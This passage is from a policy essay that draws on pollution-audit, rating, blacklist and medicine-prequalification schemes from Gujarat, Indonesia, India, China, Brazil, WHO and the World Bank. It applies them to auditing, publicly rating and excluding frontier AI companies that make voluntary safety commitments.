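Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so they tested them as one package. The results therefore don't show how much random assignment achieved compared with backchecks or pay. Pay may have mattered. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the plants in the new system and hardly changed at the others. But the bonus started for all auditors in the new system at once, so something else could have caused part of the rise.

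The parts probably also depend on each other. If companies still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and an occasional backcheck might not be enough to deter them. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep inventing numbers. If they were assigned by lottery but paid less than it costs to take the measurements, they would still have to skip some of the work. A government that adopted only the cheapest part could easily get none of the benefit.

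The experiment lasted only two years, and backcheckers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. Gujarat nevertheless adopted the approach statewide. According to J-PAL, since March 2015 software has assigned auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant, and plants have paid a fixed price for audits. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, attributes the adoption partly to local conditions. Courts had long supervised pollution control in Gujarat, citizens had campaigned on it, and even the industries and auditors agreed the old system was failing. Frontier labs may be less willing to give up choosing their auditors, because no comparable failure has yet discredited letting them choose.

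### More inspections or better-aimed ones

If audits are unreliable, a regulator could send its own inspectors more often. The same economists tested this in Gujarat during the same years (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and did not let the board choose where the extra visits went. According to J-PAL's summary of the paper, 481 of 960 high-polluting plants received the extra inspections and the other 479 served as a comparison. Each of the 481 got a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter.

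Doubling the number of inspections raised compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose itself. When the board used its own judgement, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten visits. Duflo and colleagues modelled the board's choices and estimated that its targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that better monitoring would reduce emissions further, since the board's information about who was polluting was still poor.

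The two experiments randomised different things, so their findings about randomness don't conflict. In the audit experiment, a lottery chose the auditor, which broke the tie between auditor and client. The inspection experiment used a lottery to choose which plants to visit, so those visits made no use of what the board knew. For AI, this suggests drawing the auditor by lot and using judgement to decide which models and controls to examine most closely. Some random checks are still worth keeping, because without them a lab that had given no cause for suspicion would know it wouldn't be checked, and a corrupt official could sell exemptions.

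### Who audits the frontier labs

AI auditing under the White House accord looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A lottery | The company |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed price | The company |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody | Engineering colleges, for one reading in five | Nobody |
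| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year | None |

Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work. She also points to a new service from the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These measures could improve an honest auditor's work. But Gujarat's old system also required qualifications and threatened bad auditors with the loss of their licence, and auditors still invented readings. As long as a company chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who reports bad news risks losing the client.

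The other weakness is limited access. An auditor who can only send questions to a finished model, as a customer would, may miss most of what matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, each with deeper access and more confidence in the conclusion than the last. An audit at the lowest level lasts a few weeks. The auditor can query several versions of a model through its programming interface and see a small amount of non-public information. A more extensive audit takes months and includes a partial view of the system's inner workings, interviews with staff, and the company's full safety cases (documents arguing that a system is safe enough to use). At the highest level, auditors continuously verify the company's conduct, using methods designed to catch deliberate deception.

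A government without experts could use these levels by writing a minimum level into a commitment and asking the auditor to confirm in writing what access the company gave. A company's refusal to give the required access would then trigger sanctions. The government would learn little from an audit at the lowest level if the company was hiding something.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven American compliance systems, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to design three ways of protecting frontier models from theft and misuse. In the strictest, a new government institute would inspect developers in person, and government teams would independently try to break into their systems. These break-in attempts come close to a backcheck, since they don't rely on the word of the developer or its auditor. The two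 lighter designs, one for companies that sell to the federal government and one run by the industry, rely on third-party assessors and automated scans for vulnerabilities.

A government could borrow more of the Gujarat model without waiting for such an institute. Each signatory would pay a fixed fee into a pool it does not control. An official would pick each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, excluding any with recent business ties to the company. The fee would have to be far higher than $900 to cover a serious audit. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could refuse to take part, but its refusal would be public and easy to verify.

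Random assignment of auditors would be harder with AI labs than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were working in the first year. Few firms can evaluate a frontier model, and a new auditor may need months to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues expected this difficulty in complex settings and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. A term of two or three years might suit a frontier lab, if the lab cannot dismiss the auditor early or decide whether to renew the contract.

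### The expertise that backchecks need

A regulator that lacks the expertise to test a model could have others backcheck the auditors' tests. In Gujarat, the board certified the engineering colleges, and their staff took the readings. The colleges audited a different, more heavily polluting class of plants, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. At the end of the first year, the board received a summary of each auditor's accuracy, which an official could read without knowing how to sample boiler stack gas.

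University laboratories or public institutes, including institutes abroad, could take on the colleges' role for AI. Some academics depend on frontier labs for funding or computing power and would have to declare it. The regulator would run the lottery, hold the money and compare two sets of results. It would still need a few people competent enough to choose the backcheckers and notice when something was badly wrong.

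Because there are few frontier labs, the backcheckers should repeat some of the tests in every audit rather than all of the tests in a few audits. If each test has an independent 20% chance of being backchecked, an auditor who falsifies one result has an 80% chance of escaping detection. That chance falls to 33% for an auditor who falsifies five results and 11% for one who falsifies ten.

Tests on AI models are hard to repeat because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next, and a company may update the model between the audit and the backcheck. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures. To repeat a test on an AI model, the company would have to keep an unchanged copy, and the auditor would have to record every instruction and setting. Even then, two honest teams would sometimes get different results. Pollution readings vary too, so the Gujarat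 scheme averaged the differences across several pollutants before setting an auditor's pay, which meant that one odd reading had less effect on an honest auditor. A regulator that fined a lab whenever two tests disagreed would impose many wrongful sanctions. It would do better to order a third test, by another team, when the disagreement is large.

Backchecks don't fully answer the objection, because they can show only whether the auditor carried out the agreed tests honestly. Someone with expertise still has to decide which tests matter and what result is unacceptable. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, while the Seoul signatories set their own risk thresholds. Governments could share the work of writing a common set of tests, but they would have to revise it often as models improve. Backchecks can greatly reduce the number of experts a regulator needs on its own staff, but a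 state with no access to experts should limit itself to checking dates and documents.

### Staff and incident reports

Employees often know about a skipped process long before any auditor does. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to company emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. An outside tester might eventually have found the weakness, but only insiders could have known about the warnings at the time.

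A tip of this kind can turn a technical question into one about records. If an engineer alleges that the company skipped a promised test, an official can ask for the test's date and results, but the official will need an expert if the allegation is that the test was badly designed. Either kind of tip should start an inquiry and not serve as proof, since employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and punishing companies on their word alone would raise q. Tips are probably most useful for improving the targeting that worked in Gujarat, by showing a regulator with few inspectors where to send them.

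Employees will not report a breach if doing so would end their careers. Of the three compliance systems that Mitch and colleagues designed, only the one backed by new legislation includes whistleblower reporting and protections. A state that hosts no frontier lab can do less, because the best-informed employees work under another country's laws. It could still accept confidential reports from them and protect people who work for the company's local office or customers.

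All three systems require companies to report incidents. A clerk can detect a breach of this duty by comparing the date of an incident with the date of its report. But if companies expect a penalty for every incident they report, they have a reason to report fewer and to look less hard for them. The lab with the best monitoring could then have the worst record. A regulator can reduce this problem by punishing late reporting and concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves.

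To discover that a company concealed an incident, the regulator needs a source the company does not control, such as staff or victims. The owner of a system that a model broke into, for example, may notice the intrusion independently. If the regulator also collects reports from victims, it can compare them with the companies' reports and ask the company concerned about any incident that appears in only one set.

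## Public naming

A regulator that finds a breach can publicise it. It does not need to win in court or collect a fine, so even a government that usually loses its lawsuits can use public naming. The penalty comes from people who learn of the breach, such as customers, neighbours, investors or the company's own staff, and its size depends on how much they care.

A typical rating scheme has five steps:

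1. The rater collects data on each company from the company's own reports, inspections and public records.
2. It turns the data into a simple grade, because few people can interpret raw measurements.
3. It tells each company its grade in private and says when it will publish.
4. It publishes the grades and tries to get them into the news.
5. It repeats the exercise regularly, so that a company can earn a better grade or lose a good one.

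The private notice lets a company correct errors in it before anyone else sees them, which makes wrongful sanctions less likely. It also gives a company that did break its promise time to remedy the breach.

### PROPER, Indonesia's colour ratings

Indonesian industry often grew by more than 10% a year in the 1980s and early 1990s, and its factories polluted the rivers heavily. In 1989 the government began the Clean River programme, in which provincial vice-governors and factories agreed on pollution cuts. The agreements were not legally binding, and the government kept their details secret. The programme seemed to reduce some pollution, but the national environment agency, BAPEDAL, had little ability to punish polluters. *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs* (García, Afsah and Sterner, 2008) reports that the agency never imposed a fine in the early 1990s,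 and that the authorities lost 90% of their environmental and health court cases.

In June 1995 BAPEDAL launched the Program for Pollution Control, Evaluation and Rating, or PROPER. It selected 187 large water polluters, which could not refuse to take part, and gave each a colour. Makarim, Ridho and colleagues (1995), in *What Is PROPER?*, an account by the agency's staff and World Bank economists who built the scheme, set out the criteria and the first results:

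| Colour | What it meant | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Met the green criteria, controlled air pollution and hazardous waste equally well, and made extensive use of clean technology | 0 |
| Green | Polluted at least 50% less than the law allowed, with good maintenance, records and waste disposal | 5 |
| Blue | Met the legal standards | 61 |
| Red | Made some effort, but did not meet the standards | 115 |
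| Black | Made no effort, or caused serious environmental damage | 6 |

BAPEDAL started with each plant's own monthly reports. If a plant admitted a violation, the agency accepted the report. If the plant reported none, staff looked for inspection results to confirm this, and inspected the plant themselves if they found none. A plant that exceeded the limit for one pollutant in one month out of six could not be rated blue. Staff from every division discussed the gold, green and black ratings before the agency confirmed them. BAPEDAL was this strict because it expected environmental groups to distrust ratings from a government committed to rapid industrial growth.

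BAPEDAL told the plants their colour ratings privately in June 1995 and said that it would publish new ratings in December. It released the December ratings one industry at a time to keep them in the news for longer. García López, Sterner and Afsah (2004), in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, followed 168 plants that were rated in all the main rounds. In June, 59 of them met the standards. By December, before the agency had published the full ratings, 70 did, and five of the six plants rated black had improved. By July 1997, 88 plants met the standards.

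The plants might have cleaned up anyway, so García López and colleagues compared them with 56 factories from the Clean River programme that PROPER did not rate. They used monthly readings from two years before the launch to two years after it. The readings covered biochemical and chemical oxygen demand, two measures of how much oxygen it takes to break down the waste in water. Among plants with poor records, PROPER cut concentrations of biochemical oxygen demand by 32% and of chemical oxygen demand by 33%. Biochemical oxygen demand fell by 16% soon after a plant joined, and from the sixth month by a further 19% of the remaining level. The researchers found no reliable effect among plants with good records.

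This is good evidence by the standards of the field, but it is weaker than a randomised trial. BAPEDAL chose which plants to rate, although the researchers found no systematic difference between the two groups. Afsah had also helped build the scheme he was evaluating. A plant could lower its concentrations by diluting its waste, but the incomplete data on water use showed an increase of only about 10%. For 44 plants with poor records, the researchers estimated that PROPER had reduced discharges by 6.2 tonnes a day on the first measure and 11.6 on the second.

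The self-reported data are a bigger concern. Plants supplied 34.5% of the biochemical readings and 39.5% of the chemical ones themselves. Their biochemical readings were lower than the authorities' by about 13% at plants with poor records and 24% at plants with good ones. García López and colleagues adjusted for this, and the estimated effect of PROPER hardly changed. But they assumed that plants under-reported by the same amount throughout, although plants had more reason to under-report once they faced a public rating. This is less of a concern for the plants with poor records, where PROPER had its clearest effect, because inspectors took more than 70% of the readings there.

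García López and colleagues put the scheme's cost at about $350 per firm a year. In their 2008 paper they gave a figure of $740, based on an average budget of $200,000, of which 65% went on monitoring and inspections. Even the higher figure is less than Gujarat later paid for one audit.

PROPER had expanded to 324 plants by June 1998, when it collapsed in the Asian financial crisis. Only 76 of the 168 plants then met the standards, down from 88 a year earlier, probably because struggling companies had more urgent concerns than their colour rating. The government revived the scheme in 2002 with broader criteria.

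### Which plants responded, and why

Foreign-owned plants responded most. García and colleagues studied 145 plants and allowed for their size, industry, location and first rating. Compared with private Indonesian ownership, foreign ownership raised the chance of a better colour by about 26 percentage points in the first six months and 35 points over two years. The numbers are small but the difference is large: seven of the eight foreign-owned plants that started red had improved by July 1997, against 25 of 72 private domestic ones.

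Foreign owners had weaker political connections than Indonesian ones, and campaigners could embarrass them at home as well as in Indonesia. They also had better access to credit and modern equipment, so cleaning up may have cost them less. The study can't separate these explanations. If lower cleanup costs were the main reason, naming would have less effect on a company whose promise is expensive to keep, however much it dislikes bad publicity.

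Plants on Java, the most crowded and best-connected island, also improved faster in the first six months, but their lead then disappeared. Plants first rated red or black improved far more often than the rest. Nabiel Makarim, the official who conceived PROPER, had expected this because he thought Indonesians' fear of losing face made bad publicity a stronger incentive than good publicity. But the first cuts in pollution are usually the cheapest, which would produce the same pattern.

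Afsah, Blackman and Ratunanda (2004), in *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?*, surveyed plants in PROPER and concluded that the scheme worked largely by teaching managers how much their plants polluted and how to reduce it. The survey suggested that publication was still necessary, because the new information worked together with pressure from outside.

This part of PROPER's success may not carry over to AI. A frontier lab usually knows much more about its models than any outside rater, so its engineers would learn little from a grade. Its directors might still learn something, much as García and colleagues thought foreign head offices could learn from the ratings what their Indonesian subsidiaries were doing.

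### Ratings in India and China

India's Green Rating Project shows that a non-governmental organisation with no legal powers can rate companies. The Centre for Science and Environment, a campaigning organisation, began the project in 1997. The project scores each plant from 0 to 100 on its environmental impact, from raw materials to product disposal, and converts the score into a rating of zero to five leaves. Inspectors check the company's data against other sources, and each plant gets a detailed profile to review before publication. A panel from industry, government, the courts, universities and non-governmental organisations supervises the project.

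The first ratings, in July 1999, covered all 28 of India's large pulp and paper mills. Manmohan Singh, later the prime minister, released them, and every major daily newspaper covered them. In *Does Disclosure Reduce Pollution?*, Powers, Blackman and colleagues (2008) followed the 22 mills that the project rated again in 2004. They found that the ratings had no significant effect on pollution at the average mill, but the dirtiest mills, which had a single leaf, did respond. They estimated that a typical one-leaf mill cut its suspended solids, the particles in its waste water, by 65% between 1996 and 2003, and would have cut them by 46% without the rating. The figures for chemical oxygen demand were 63% and 54%, a difference that could be due to chance.

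The project had rated every large mill, so no similar unrated mills were left for comparison. Powers and colleagues instead projected the earlier trend forward and adjusted for changes such as wood and chlorine prices, a less reliable method than the one used for PROPER. Five other mills closed permanently between the two ratings, at least two of them partly because of environmental protests. Mills in richer districts responded more strongly, perhaps because residents or local regulators put more pressure on them.

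China's GreenWatch resembles PROPER more closely. Wang, Bi and colleagues describe a scheme in which officials rated firms green, blue, yellow, red or black, from best to worst, and published the ratings in the media. The first two cities were Zhenjiang, in Jiangsu province, and Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia. According to *Small but Effective Moves towards A Greener China* (2009), the pilot ran in 1999 and 2000, after which Zhenjiang kept the scheme and Hohhot dropped it. Jin, Wang and Wheeler surveyed managers for *The impact of environmental performance rating and disclosure* and found that the ratings had increased the pressure managers felt from markets and other outsiders.

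Jin, Wang and Wheeler (2010) found in *Environmental Performance Rating and Disclosure* that rated firms in China improved more than unrated ones. But firms moderately over the limits improved more than the worst offenders. One likely reason is that a firm just short of a better colour can reach it at modest cost, while a very dirty firm would have to spend heavily to change its colour. The rater's choice of thresholds therefore affects which firms try to improve. PROPER used both red and black partly for this reason, since a pass-or-fail rating would have treated firms that nearly complied the same as firms that made no effort.

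### Brazil's list of municipalities

Brazil publicly named municipalities, rather than companies, for deforestation. In 2007, 36 of the 547 municipalities in the Amazon biome accounted for 45% of its deforestation. The environment ministry published a list of 36 priority municipalities in January 2008 and had added 14 more by 2011. It based the list on official deforestation statistics drawn from satellite images, so it didn't rely on evidence from the municipalities themselves.

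The criteria were the total area deforested, the area deforested in the previous three years, and an increase in deforestation in at least three of the past five years. The ministry did not publish how it weighed them. Cisneros, Zhou and Börner (2015), in *Naming and Shaming for Conservation*, could not reproduce the list from the criteria and found that three of the municipalities met none of them. The conditions for leaving were much clearer. From 2009, a municipality had to register at least 80% of its eligible land and keep deforestation below 40 square kilometres a year. Only six had left by 2012.

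Other penalties came with the listing. Landowners, even those who had never broken the law, needed a certified map of their property to get permission to clear forest. Federal environmental police concentrated their fines and embargoes on the listed municipalities. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, also notes that the approval of subsidised loans changed and that meatpackers refused to buy cattle from embargoed farms.

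Cisneros and colleagues compared the 50 listed municipalities with similar unlisted ones and estimated that listing reduced deforestation by about 25%, a result significant only at the 10% level. The same method implied a reduction of about 63% when the comparison included all unlisted municipalities, many of which had hardly any deforestation to begin with. The Climate Policy Initiative estimated a 35% reduction between 2008 and 2011, or 11,369 square kilometres of forest.

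Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in deforestation to credit to the naming. Cisneros and colleagues still found an effect after they allowed for inspections, land registration and rural credit, and they cite Paragominas, where local leaders began a campaign to reduce deforestation partly to repair the municipality's image. But Assunção and Rocha (2019) concluded in *Getting greener by going black* that Brazil's list worked mainly through closer monitoring and law enforcement. If they are right, a government that lacks the capacity to monitor and enforce should not expect the same result from publishing a list.

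### Scorecards for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute has published an *AI Safety Index* since December 2024, in which a panel of outside experts gives each AI developer letter grades, mostly from public information. Anthropic ranked first in the 2024 edition with a C and in both 2025 editions with a C+. Meta got an F in 2024 and a D in both 2025 editions. In 2025 no company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that could threaten human survival.

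It is hard to find a change that the index clearly caused. Meta published a safety framework in February 2025, between its F and its first D, but it had already promised in Seoul to publish one by then. The institute also changed its indicators and its panel between editions, so a better grade doesn't necessarily mean better conduct. There is no useful control group, since the index covers most of the leading labs. The study of the sixteen White House signatories has a similar limitation because it scored each company at a single date.

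A scorecard may put the least pressure on the company with the highest grade. Anthropic received the top grade in the December 2025 edition and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause two months later. One case proves little, but some well-rated plants in Indonesia also slipped. Of the plants that García López and colleagues followed, two of the four rated green and 17 of the 55 rated blue had a worse rating after six months. A scheme that mainly embarrasses the worst performers gives the leaders little reason to keep their more demanding promises.

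### The statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, critics called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). According to the statement, Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the pause commitments the company had dropped. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

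Anthropic went public the next day. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). For several reasons, the share price does not show that investors ignored the statement or that naming does not work on frontier labs.

The shares had no public market price before the statement, so there is nothing to compare the first day's trading with. They might have risen by 17% despite the statement or by 25% without it. Whether naming appears to have hurt Anthropic also depends on the date chosen. Within a week the shares had fallen below the offer price, as Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December Fortune put them about 45% above it.

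Investors also react mainly to news. They had known since February that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitments, so they may have taken this into account long before November. Some may have welcomed the accusation that Anthropic was racing ahead, because a company that releases models sooner could earn more.

Researchers deal with these problems by studying many companies and announcements. They estimate how each share would have moved with the rest of the market, and treat the difference between its actual movement and that estimate, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the news. Shreekant Gupta and Bishwanath Goldar found that poor Green Ratings led to negative abnormal returns for Indian companies, according to Powers and colleagues. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen studied 130 American firms and found that bad publicity about toxic emissions was associated with falling share prices.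 According to García López and colleagues, the firms whose shares fell furthest then made the largest cuts in emissions.

A regulator should look for those later cuts. If Anthropic restores its pause commitments or makes firmer ones in the next year, the statement may have helped even if its shares do well. If the company changes nothing, a fall in its shares would have punished it without making anyone safer.

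### When naming works

A company needs to know what would earn it a better grade. PROPER based its ratings on discharge limits that had been law since 1991, and it gave each plant a one-page checklist of its failings. Brazil's criteria for listing a municipality were unclear, but its conditions for leaving the list were exact, which may matter more. A promise such as "hire an external auditor by 31 December" gives a company a clear target, unlike a verdict that it is "not safe".

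Both the companies and the public have to trust the rater. None of the plants had contested its rating by November 1995, five months after BAPEDAL told them their colours. The World Bank noted that PROPER also put pressure on the agency to improve its methods, because the agency needed people to trust the results. The Green Rating Project shows that a campaigning group can rate companies credibly if it checks its data carefully and lets outsiders supervise it. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety both campaign on AI risk, so a lab can dismiss their verdicts as advocacy. A rater paid by the labs would be hard for the public to trust, because it would have the same incentive to favour its clients as the Gujarat auditors had.

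A rating also works only if some of its readers, not necessarily customers, can hurt the company. Most plants in PROPER sold their goods to other businesses, and García and colleagues thought that the plants' workers had too few other job options to demand much. Pressure probably came from neighbours, the media and owners abroad instead. People who live beside a polluted river know that they have a problem and which factory to complain about, whereas the people an unsafe AI model might harm are scattered across the world and mostly do not know they are at risk. Naming an AI company therefore relies more on organised audiences, such as large customers, investors, employees and governments.

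A company based in California may care little about what citizens and newspapers in a poor state say about it. PROPER could embarrass foreign owners because their plants in Indonesia had neighbours and local managers. A small state's rating would get more attention if several governments published the same rating on the same day, or if a newspaper in the company's home country reported it.

A government with no AI specialists could still rate the six companies that signed the White House accord. It could rate a company blue if it had met all three December deadlines, red if it had missed one or two, and black if it had missed all three. It could send each company its colour in the first week of January, allow two weeks for corrections, publish the ratings, and repeat the process after the January deadline for minimum standards.

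Such a rating would be cheap and hard to dispute, but the public could easily mistake a blue rating for proof that a company's models were safe. The government should print a warning about this next to the colour, and keep green for companies whose controls an independent auditor has tested and found to work.

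## Procurement exclusion

A government can punish a company by buying from others instead. It does not have to collect a fine from a head office abroad, so the share of the penalty it actually collects (s in the deterrence condition) is close to 1. But the penalty cannot exceed what the company would have earned from that government.

Some buyers keep a blacklist of companies they refuse to deal with, and others buy only from an approved list. A government has to show that a company misbehaved before blacklisting it, whereas an approved list requires the company to show that it meets a standard before the government will buy from it. An approved list therefore suits a government with few experts, provided it can find someone competent to draw up the list. For medicines, many poor countries and their donors use the World Health Organization's (WHO) list.

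### How WHO prequalifies a medicine

A health ministry without a good laboratory can't tell whether a cheap malaria tablet contains the right dose. WHO began its prequalification programme in 1987 to advise UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, on which vaccines to buy. It added medicines in 2001, when low-cost generic drugs, mostly from India, were entering the market. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification*, a review by a research organisation, describes the process:

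1. WHO announces which products it will assess, such as a particular drug at a particular dose. Any manufacturer of that product can apply.
2. The manufacturer submits a dossier on the product's safety, effectiveness and production, and on practical matters such as whether it survives storage in high heat.
3. WHO's assessors review the dossier. They aim to take 270 days, or 100 if a regulator WHO trusts has already approved the product.
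4. Inspectors visit the factory, where they examine documents, watch the production line and interview staff.
5. WHO adds the product to a public list, which also names the factories it has approved.
6. The manufacturer reports any later changes, and WHO can inspect again, suspend the product or remove it from the list.

WHO agrees inspection dates with manufacturers, so its inspections are a weaker test of honesty than the unannounced backchecks in Gujarat. However, WHO also surveys the quality of listed medicines in the field. Manufacturers pay WHO fees that cover roughly 30% of the programme's annual budget of $30–40 million, but they cannot switch to a more lenient assessor, as a plant in Gujarat could under the old system.

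In 2004 WHO delisted several HIV medicines made by the Indian companies Cipla and Ranbaxy, after inspectors found problems at the contract laboratories that had compared the medicines with the original drugs. Cipla's medicines returned to the list later that year. The company had to supply better evidence but did not have to admit guilt or pay a fine.

### Why manufacturers want to be on the list

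WHO prequalification is valuable to a manufacturer because most international procurement agencies require it for the products WHO covers, although it gives no legal right to sell a medicine anywhere. An external assessment published by WHO (2019) estimated that donors and large agencies spent about $3.5 billion a year on markets that prequalification had opened. The number of manufacturers with at least one prequalified medicine rose from 9 in 2003 to 72 in 2018, and more than 40% of them were from developing countries.

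Donors' rules matter as much as WHO's inspections. Nebot Giralt, Ronse and Ravinetto (2020, *A survey of nongovernmental organizations on their use of WHO's prequalification programme*) interviewed staff at 15 small and medium-sized organisations that buy medicines for poorer countries. Those that depended on outside money bought largely according to their funder's quality policy. The researchers concluded that buyers were more likely to use suppliers nobody had properly checked if the funder had no such policy and set aside no budget for quality.

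The external assessment also estimated that each dollar spent on prequalification contributed to savings of $30–40, mainly because more manufacturers competed for orders. This estimate is less certain than the growth in manufacturers because other health organisations contributed to the savings, and the assessment was a condition of a grant from Unitaid, one of the programme's main funders.

There is better evidence that listed medicines are good. In 2011 WHO published a survey of antimalarials on sale in six African countries. Of the 267 samples that laboratories tested in full, 28.5% failed, but fewer than 4% of the prequalified ones did. Part of the gap probably exists because careful manufacturers have more reason to seek a listing than careless ones. This hardly matters to a buyer, because the list separates good products from bad ones either way, but it matters more to a government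 that hopes a similar list would make AI companies behave better.

### Where an approved list falls short

WHO prequalification usually takes up to a year, after which the manufacturer has to register the medicine in every country where it wants to sell it. Rethink Priorities estimated that registration takes about two years. A list of AI models compiled at this pace would consist mainly of models their developers had already replaced. It would make more sense to list developers based on their safety controls, and then require a shorter test of each new model.

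The list also covers only about 10% of the products on WHO's list of essential medicines. The buyers whom Nebot Giralt and colleagues interviewed wanted it to include more antibiotics, cancer drugs and treatments for high blood pressure. A buyer that bought only prequalified products would have to leave many patients untreated.

Bad products can also get in through distributors. WHO approves a particular medicine from a particular factory, but small organisations mostly buy from wholesalers, which it does not check. Some interviewees wanted WHO to prequalify distributors too. AI procurement has a similar weakness, because a ministry may never deal with a frontier lab directly. It might buy a translation service from a local software firm that uses the lab's model, without knowing which model it is paying for.

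### Reliance

Reliance means that a regulator uses another authority's assessment instead of doing its own. Under WHO's Collaborative Registration Procedure, for example, WHO shares its assessment and inspection reports with national regulators, who still make their own decisions but do not have to repeat the technical work. According to Rethink Priorities, the median time to register a medicine this way was 90 days, compared with about two years by the ordinary route.

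Few countries could do all the work themselves. WHO uses its Global Benchmarking Tool to grade medicines regulators from level one to four, and regards those at level three or above as working well. In 2018 it reported that only 50 of its 194 member states (26%) could enforce adequate quality standards. Regulators in Ghana, Nigeria and other countries have since reached level three, so the share is probably somewhat higher now.

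Relying on someone else's assessment also means inheriting its mistakes. If WHO wrongly approves a medicine, dozens of countries may register it, even though one of them might have caught the problem in a separate review. WHO takes precautions when it relies on others. For example, it accepts vaccine applications only from countries with a functional regulator, because vaccines vary more from batch to batch than most medicines do.

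A small state could rely on a foreign AI safety institute in the same way, but it would need to know what the institute had tested, how much access it had to the model, and whether the company had changed the model since. It would also need some assurance that the institute was independent of its own government, which may want the country's AI companies to sell abroad. No body yet grades AI institutes as WHO grades medicines regulators, though such grades would help the states least able to judge an institute themselves.

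### World Bank debarment

The World Bank, which lends governments money for projects such as roads and hospitals, keeps the best-known international blacklist. It can debar a company for fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstructing an investigation on a project it finances. The Bank's investigators present evidence to an official who can suspend the company and propose a sanction, which the company can appeal to a separate board. The usual starting point is a three-year debarment, after which the company must show that it has met conditions, such as setting up a compliance programme, before it can win contracts again.

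Since 2010, the World Bank and four regional development banks have enforced each other's debarments of more than a year. Each bank relies on the others' decisions, so one investigation can shut a company out of projects financed by all five lenders. This makes the penalty (F) much larger at little extra cost.

The Bank needs to show only that misconduct was more likely than not. In 2013 it debarred a subsidiary of the Canadian engineering firm SNC-Lavalin and more than 100 affiliates for ten years, largely over alleged bribery connected to a bridge in Bangladesh. A Canadian court later acquitted three men charged in connection with the bridge, after the judge excluded wiretap evidence. The debarment, which the company had accepted in a settlement, stayed in place. Such a low standard of proof raises q as well as p.

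It is hard to tell whether debarment deters corruption, because successful bribery stays hidden. A fall in the number of cases could mean that companies are bribing less or that they are hiding it better. The owners of a debarred company can also get around the ban by setting up a new company, bidding in a relative's name or working as an undeclared subcontractor. The Bank can extend a sanction to affiliates and successors, but first it has to find out who owns them.

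A banned frontier lab would struggle to disguise itself as a new company, since its models and senior staff are well known. It could more easily sell to a government through a cloud provider or a contractor. A ban therefore needs a rule requiring every supplier to declare which models its product uses. If a supplier lies, the government can take legal action over the false statement, which requires lawyers and documents but no knowledge of machine learning.

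### AI safety in government purchasing rules

The United States already has something like prequalification for cloud software. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services, and federal agencies can rely on its authorisation. Anthropic's Claude models received authorisation in June 2025 for the most sensitive unclassified work, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. But FedRAMP checks whether a service protects government data, so a company could pass even if it had skipped a promised test for biological risks.

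Other rules show how a government could put a voluntary commitment into a contract. An executive order of July 2025 told American agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. The order requires contracts to give a supplier that breaks those standards a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract, the supplier pays for removing the model. The European Union has published optional model contract clauses on risk management and human oversight for public bodies that buy AI.

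A safety clause could be equally simple, and a procurement officer could apply it without technical help. For example, a government could buy only from companies that had named an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as the six signatories of the White House accord promised to do. A company that missed the date would have 60 days to comply before ministries stopped placing new orders.

Governments can also use contracts to remove safety limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the term can no longer forbid legal uses that it considers unsafe.

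### The proposal to bar Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the chairs of two US House committees, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), says the report came from an investigation that began in April. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure among the report's twelve recommendations. Agencies do not have to follow this recommendation.

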